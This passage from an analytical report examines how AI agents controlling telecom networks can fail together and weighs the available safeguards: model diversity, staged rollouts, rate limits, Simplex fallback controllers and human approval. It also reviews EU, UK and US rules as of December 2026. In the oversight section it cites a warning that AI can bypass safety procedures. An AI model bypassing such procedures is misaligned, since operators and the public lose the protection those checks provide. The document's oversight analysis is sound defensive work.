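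These experiments make it a poor assumption that AI controllers fail independently, and they suggest that 10% is not an especially pessimistic figure for shared failures. None of the experiments used network faults, so nobody can yet give a reliable figure for network control.

### The case for one good model

Combining several weaker models can give worse results than using one good model. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard warnings, then combined their answers by majority vote. The table shows the results for chemicals with two or more warnings.

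| | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but the best model had no failures on its own. The one failed vote happened after a request to Gemini was lost to a server error. That left two models, which both had to agree, and one of them omitted a warning. A supplier's outage therefore removed the protection against another model's mistake. The experiment covered only nine chemicals, seven of them in this group, and all of Gemini's failures involved a single chemical, so it can't show whether voting is better or worse than using the best model.

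The beta-factor method produces a similar result. If three controllers each fail once in 1,000 occasions and 10% of those failures are shared, a majority vote among them fails about once in 9,800. A single controller that fails once in 10,000 occasions is slightly more reliable and needs no voting software, which can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voting program with a 5% failure rate would largely erase the vote's advantage even over the second-best model.

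Using a stronger model can also reduce joint failures more than using a different one. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the first agent's job to Grok 4.5, both agents failed on only 33 of the 1,901 scorable tasks, or 1.7%. The second agent still used the small Mistral model, but it did better because it received better work. Whenever Grok failed, the second agent failed too, so the remaining failures were far from independent.

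Buying the best model may be the right choice for an individual operator even if all its competitors buy the same one, but the result can be bad for the country. Suppose there are four operators of equal size. If they use four different models, each operator has a serious failure once every five years. If they all use the best model, each has one only once every ten years, but all four fail at the same time.

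| Over 20 years | Failures, counted per operator | Times all four networks fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 16 | Almost certainly none |
| One better model | 8 | 2 |

The shared model halves the number of failures, so by that measure each operator's customers are better off. But when one network fails, people can often make emergency calls through another, as they could in parts of Portugal during the 2025 blackout, and they lose that option when all four fail. Whether the shared model is better overall depends on how much worse one national failure is than four separate ones, and no operator has to bear all of that extra harm.

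Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between different organizations' agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can address. A shared model creates a similar problem even for agents that never communicate, because an operator can't see which model its competitors use.

### Variety at a lower cost

A shared model has the advantage that its supplier can correct a flaw once for everybody. With four models, the operators might have to find and repair four different flaws, each with fewer users to report it. But a correction would arrive by the same route as a bad update, so operators would still want to receive it in stages.

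Running a model on the operator's own computers lets the operator decide when to update, and makes a sudden cut-off from a distant service less harmful because the installed model keeps working. But the small models that companies can easily run themselves may make more mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, included in the chemical test to represent this type, was the weakest of the three models. Running models locally doesn't prevent shared mistakes either, because two operators that install the same open model get the same flaws.

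Using several models also has drawbacks. Xing and Lin (2025) point out in *Looking Forward* that redundant models need more computing power, energy and cooling. Different products may also clash, as L3Harris says the two types of router in the FAA's network did. Staff also have to understand how each model tends to fail.

Xing and Lin suggest matching redundancy to risk. An operator could let one model handle routine changes and ask a second only about changes that affect many cells. If those are 2% of all changes and each check takes as much computing as the original decision, the second model adds 2% to the computing needed, compared with 100% if it checked every change.

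The check could also come from something other than a language model. Xing and Lin propose comparing conclusions reached by different, independent mechanisms. For example, a short conventional program could count the customers who would lose coverage if an agent's change went ahead. The program wouldn't repeat an agent's misreading of a manual, because it doesn't read manuals. It could still approve a bad change if it used the same faulty measurements as the agent, so it would need its own source of data.

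## Safeguards: limits on automatic action, and the law

Engineers can limit how far and how fast an automatic action spreads, or require someone to approve it. Each safeguard takes capacity, money or time, and operators mostly decide for themselves how much to give up.

### Releasing changes slowly

A staged rollout catches a fault only if the first stage includes equipment that the fault affects. Suppose one base station in 500 has an old circuit board that crashes under new software. A first stage of 50 randomly chosen stations has about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 stations. An operator can improve these odds by picking stations that cover every type of hardware, but only if its inventory is accurate.

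Someone also has to connect the crash with the change that caused it. Gandalf, a Microsoft program, watches rollouts across the company's Azure cloud and stops those that seem to be causing faults. In 2020 Microsoft engineers reported that, over 18 months with Gandalf running, no bad rollout caused a major outage in Azure's computing service. About 92% of Gandalf's decisions to stop this type of rollout were right, so roughly one stop in 13 delayed a harmless change. These are Microsoft's own figures. Such a system also works best on faults that appear soon after a change, but the defect in Exchange Online did no harm for three months.

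Limiting how fast a controller can make changes caps the damage a mistake can do before anyone notices it. If a controller may change 100 sites an hour and staff take half an hour to spot an error, it can damage about 50 sites. But an urgent repair to 5,000 sites would take 50 hours under the same limit.

Twenty controllers that each keep to a limit of 100 sites an hour can together change 2,000 an hour, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole network and a way to divide it among the controllers. Bilal and colleagues propose an "operational assurance contract" that would tie each level of an agent's authority to required evidence, a limit on how much the agent may do, and a way to reverse its changes. The proposal is their own synthesis, and they don't count it as evidence that such contracts work.

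### Refusing work and separating regions

Retry limits stop waiting programs from multiplying an overload. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes allowing up to three attempts per request, but letting each client program retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. If every request failed, three attempts each would triple the load, while the 10% rule would hold it to about 1.1 times normal. Limits matter even more when programs call one another. If three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one click can send 4³, or 64, requests to the database at the bottom. A strict limit does make some requests fail when one more try would have succeeded.

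Load shedding means refusing work that a system lacks the capacity to do. Mobile networks already have a version of it. A crowded base station can make phones wait before they try to connect, and can exempt emergency calls. The operator has to rank the remaining traffic in advance, which is hard because a low-priority data connection may serve a flood pump.

Partitions between regions require more spare capacity. For example, if demand in ten equal regions varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%, a region that has to cope alone with a rise of three standard deviations needs 30% extra capacity. If all ten share their capacity, the same margin for the total is 30% ÷ √10, or about 9.5%. Sharing would save less in a national emergency, which raises demand everywhere at once. Partitions also have to hold under stress, and Microsoft's did not in November 2026.

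### What a copy of the network can predict

The NGMN Alliance lists validation on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, among the things operators need before they can trust Level 4 automation. One of the most realistic copies is CrystalNet, which Microsoft engineers described in 2017. It runs the same software as the company's routers, with their real settings, and can imitate thousands of devices within minutes. Staff used it daily to rehearse changes and found many problems that could have caused serious outages.

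CrystalNet was not meant to reproduce traffic volumes or delays. It could show that a new routing rule would cut off a data centre, but not that the rule would overload a line during the evening peak. Several of the worst outages above were overloads. To predict those, a copy of a network would also have to model traffic, which requires much more computing and data.

Belter and Głąbowski add that predicting what an action will do is different from deciding whether to allow it under current conditions. Ericsson would have each agent state the reason for a proposed action and its expected result, to support the independent check the company recommends.

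### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex design lets engineers use a controller they can't prove safe by pairing it with a simple controller they have proved safe. A decision module chooses which of the two is in charge. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the module has to switch to the simple controller before the unproven controller can push the system out of the recoverable states, which are those from which the simple controller could keep the system safe indefinitely.

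For example, an AI controller puts mobile cells to sleep to save power, and the simple controller wakes them all. The figures here are invented, but the calculation follows the method in the paper. Waking the cells takes three minutes, and demand can rise by 2% of the area's capacity each minute, so the area needs at least 6% spare capacity to be recoverable. In the worst minute, demand takes another 2% and the AI puts another 4% to sleep, so the module switches to the simple controller when spare capacity falls below 12%. It needs a wider margin before returning control to the AI, or control could switch back and forth every minute. If that margin is three worst-case minutes above the 6% minimum, the AI takes over again above 24%.

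In the original design, the simple controller stayed in charge permanently once it took over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after its mistake. Its examples include an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing an obstacle field.

Proving even a simple controller safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system goes ahead only while it has a backup plan it has already checked. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

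### Why networks lack a single safe state

An aircraft about to hit the ground has an obvious escape. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system. Its simple controller performs one preset manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up. A phone network has no equivalent action that is safe in all conditions. Waking every cell protects service on a busy evening but drains the batteries during a power cut. Restoring the previous day's routes may send traffic to a cable that has since broken.

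A system with more controllers needs a much larger safety margin. In the cell example, the module switches at 12% spare capacity because one AI can remove 4% in a minute. If *n* independent controllers can each remove 4%, the threshold becomes 8% + 4*n*%. That is 28% for five controllers and 88% for twenty, so the simple controller would be in charge nearly all the time.

The distributed version of Simplex avoids this by splitting each shared limit equally between neighbouring agents beforehand, so neither has to know what the other plans to do. Twenty controllers sharing the original 4% permitted change would get 0.2% each. The network would be safe, but a controller with a good reason to act could do very little, even if the other nineteen were idle.

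The proof also assumes that the agents are all physically alike, follow known equations, and use the scheme. It covers safety rules for single agents and pairs of neighbours, which suits robots that must not collide. But capacity in a phone network can depend on dozens of controllers at once, and different companies build the equipment. The closest system to telecom in the paper's case studies is a microgrid, a small local electricity network.

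Belter and Głąbowski regard the choice of fallback as an open problem. Another open problem is which controller should prevail when their goals can't be measured on the same scale, for example when one protects radio quality and another limits cloud costs. Simplex is more promising for a small part of the network, such as the tilt of a single antenna, that has a clear safe setting.

### Whether people can supervise fast automation

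A person who took one minute to approve each of T-Mobile's 30,000 storm adjustments would need 500 hours. Operators can instead have people watch the automation and intervene when something looks wrong, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers watched a pointer for occasional irregular jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour.

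Reliable automation can make supervision worse. In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers perform a flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People did much better when monitoring was their only task, so an operator might need supervisors with no other duties, which would reduce the savings from automation.

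Review also delays good repairs. Suppose an agent can restore service to 10,000 customers immediately, but waiting for approval takes 19 minutes. The delay adds 190,000 customer-minutes of outage. A bad repair that disconnected a million customers for an hour would add 60 million. Approval is worth the delay only if it prevents at least one such mistake in about 316 repairs. That favours reviewing changes that could affect many customers and letting small ones proceed without approval.

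Supervisors may also lose the skills they need to take over, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation removes the routine work that keeps them in practice, but they still have to take control when the situation is unusually difficult.

Later evidence supports her in part. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, while they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for finding growths. Doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors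 at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

None of these studies involved network engineers, but diagnosing a fault is closer to the pilots' mental tasks than to hand-flying. The obvious remedy is regular practice, such as running one region manually for a day, though repairs would be slower. Operators could also test their reviewers by adding bad proposals to the approval queue, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, provided that nobody could carry out the proposals by accident.

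### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act's strict rules for high-risk systems will probably not cover most AI network controllers. Those rules apply to AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. They require suppliers to design for human oversight, keep records, and make the system resilient to errors, including those caused by interaction with other systems. Companies that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them.

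The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a government must have designated the AI's user as a critical entity. The Commission gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre as an example. It excludes AI that optimizes a network,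 predicts its load or manages trouble tickets.

This boundary is hard to justify by the possible harm. The same guidance treats AI traffic control as a safety component, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, but a failed phone network can prevent people from calling an ambulance. Recital 55 of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, that would exclude a controller the network needs to run. The guidelines were still a draft in September, so the Commission could change the examples.

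McCann FitzGerald notes that the rules won't apply to covered systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers update AI models often, so operators will need to know which updates count as significant.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, applies to telecom operators whatever software they use. *ETNO-GSMA feedback on draft implementing act under the NIS2 Directive* explains that the directive now contains security rules that used to be in the EU's telecom code. Operators must manage the risk of accidents as well as attacks, plan how to keep services running, and consider weaknesses at their direct suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. National laws put the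 directive into effect, so the details vary by country.

The US Federal Communications Commission's long-standing rules require operators to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. Operators normally have two hours to send the first notice. Ofcom, the British regulator, also collects reports of significant outages.

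In December 2025, CISA, other US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. It fits power stations and railways better than phone networks, though it is relevant to the power and cooling of telecom sites. CISA warns that learned models can gradually stop matching the process they represent and that AI can bypass safety procedures. It recommends human oversight and ways for systems to fail safely, and advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

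| Rule | Main duty for an operator | Interaction between operators' systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Oversee covered systems from December 2027 | Requires resilience to other systems, but excludes most network controllers |
| NIS2 | Manage risks and report significant incidents | Covers suppliers, but requires no joint tests |
| US and allied guidance | None, because it is voluntary | Advises each owner or operator separately |
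| US outage reporting | Report large outages | Counts each operator's outage separately |

None of these rules requires operators to test how their controllers behave together. NIS2 allows EU-wide assessments of critical supply chains, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to consider how sectors depend on one another. These assessments could reveal a shared weakness, but they cover suppliers and services, not how programs interact.

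Outage reporting could miss a shared fault. If the same AI error disconnected 25,000 customers at each of 20 American operators for half an hour, each operator would lose 750,000 user-minutes. No operator would reach the general reporting threshold, although together they would lose 15 million user-minutes.

### Direct oversight of shared suppliers

Financial regulators can oversee banks' technology suppliers as well as the banks themselves. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and European supervisors use them to identify critical suppliers. The supervisors can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and recommend changes. They can't order a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms stop using its service.

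The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also included Deutsche Telekom and Orange, because telecom operators supply banks. Financial supervisors can therefore examine Deutsche Telekom, but telecom regulators have no comparable register of the AI models that Deutsche Telekom and its competitors depend on. NIS2 covers cloud companies, and the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but neither creates such a register.

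The UK has had a similar system since January 2025. Financial regulators can set resilience requirements for suppliers that the Treasury has designated as critical, make them report incidents, and give them directions. The system does not cover a supplier unless the Treasury has designated it, however many banks use it.

Telecom companies object to further supply-chain rules because of the cost. The industry associations Connect Europe and GSMA Europe say in *Joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026) that planned changes to the EU's Cybersecurity Act go far beyond what is necessary and would impose unprecedented financial and operational burdens. This objection is stronger against rules that could force operators to replace equipment than against a register of AI models, which would mostly require operators to ask their vendors a question. The associations also complain about overlapping laws,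 which is an objection that applies to both the replacement rules and the register.

Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) also asked for the high-risk rules to start one year after the necessary standards became available. By October 2026 only one of the AI Act's harmonized standards, on quality management, had appeared, so their timetable would probably delay the rules beyond December 2027.

Their older argument is that the rules fit telecom poorly. In a response to European telecom regulators, GSMA and ETNO (2023) described six uses of AI in the sector, including network planning and traffic management, as having a "fundamentally low risk nature". That was reasonable for software that advised engineers or adjusted one part of a network, but it is less convincing for agents that can reconfigure thousands of sites. Still, treating every optimizer as high-risk would be excessive, since energy-saving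 software confined to ten cells can do little damage. A rule based on how many sites a controller can change without approval would distinguish between them. The Commission's draft exempts both as optimization.
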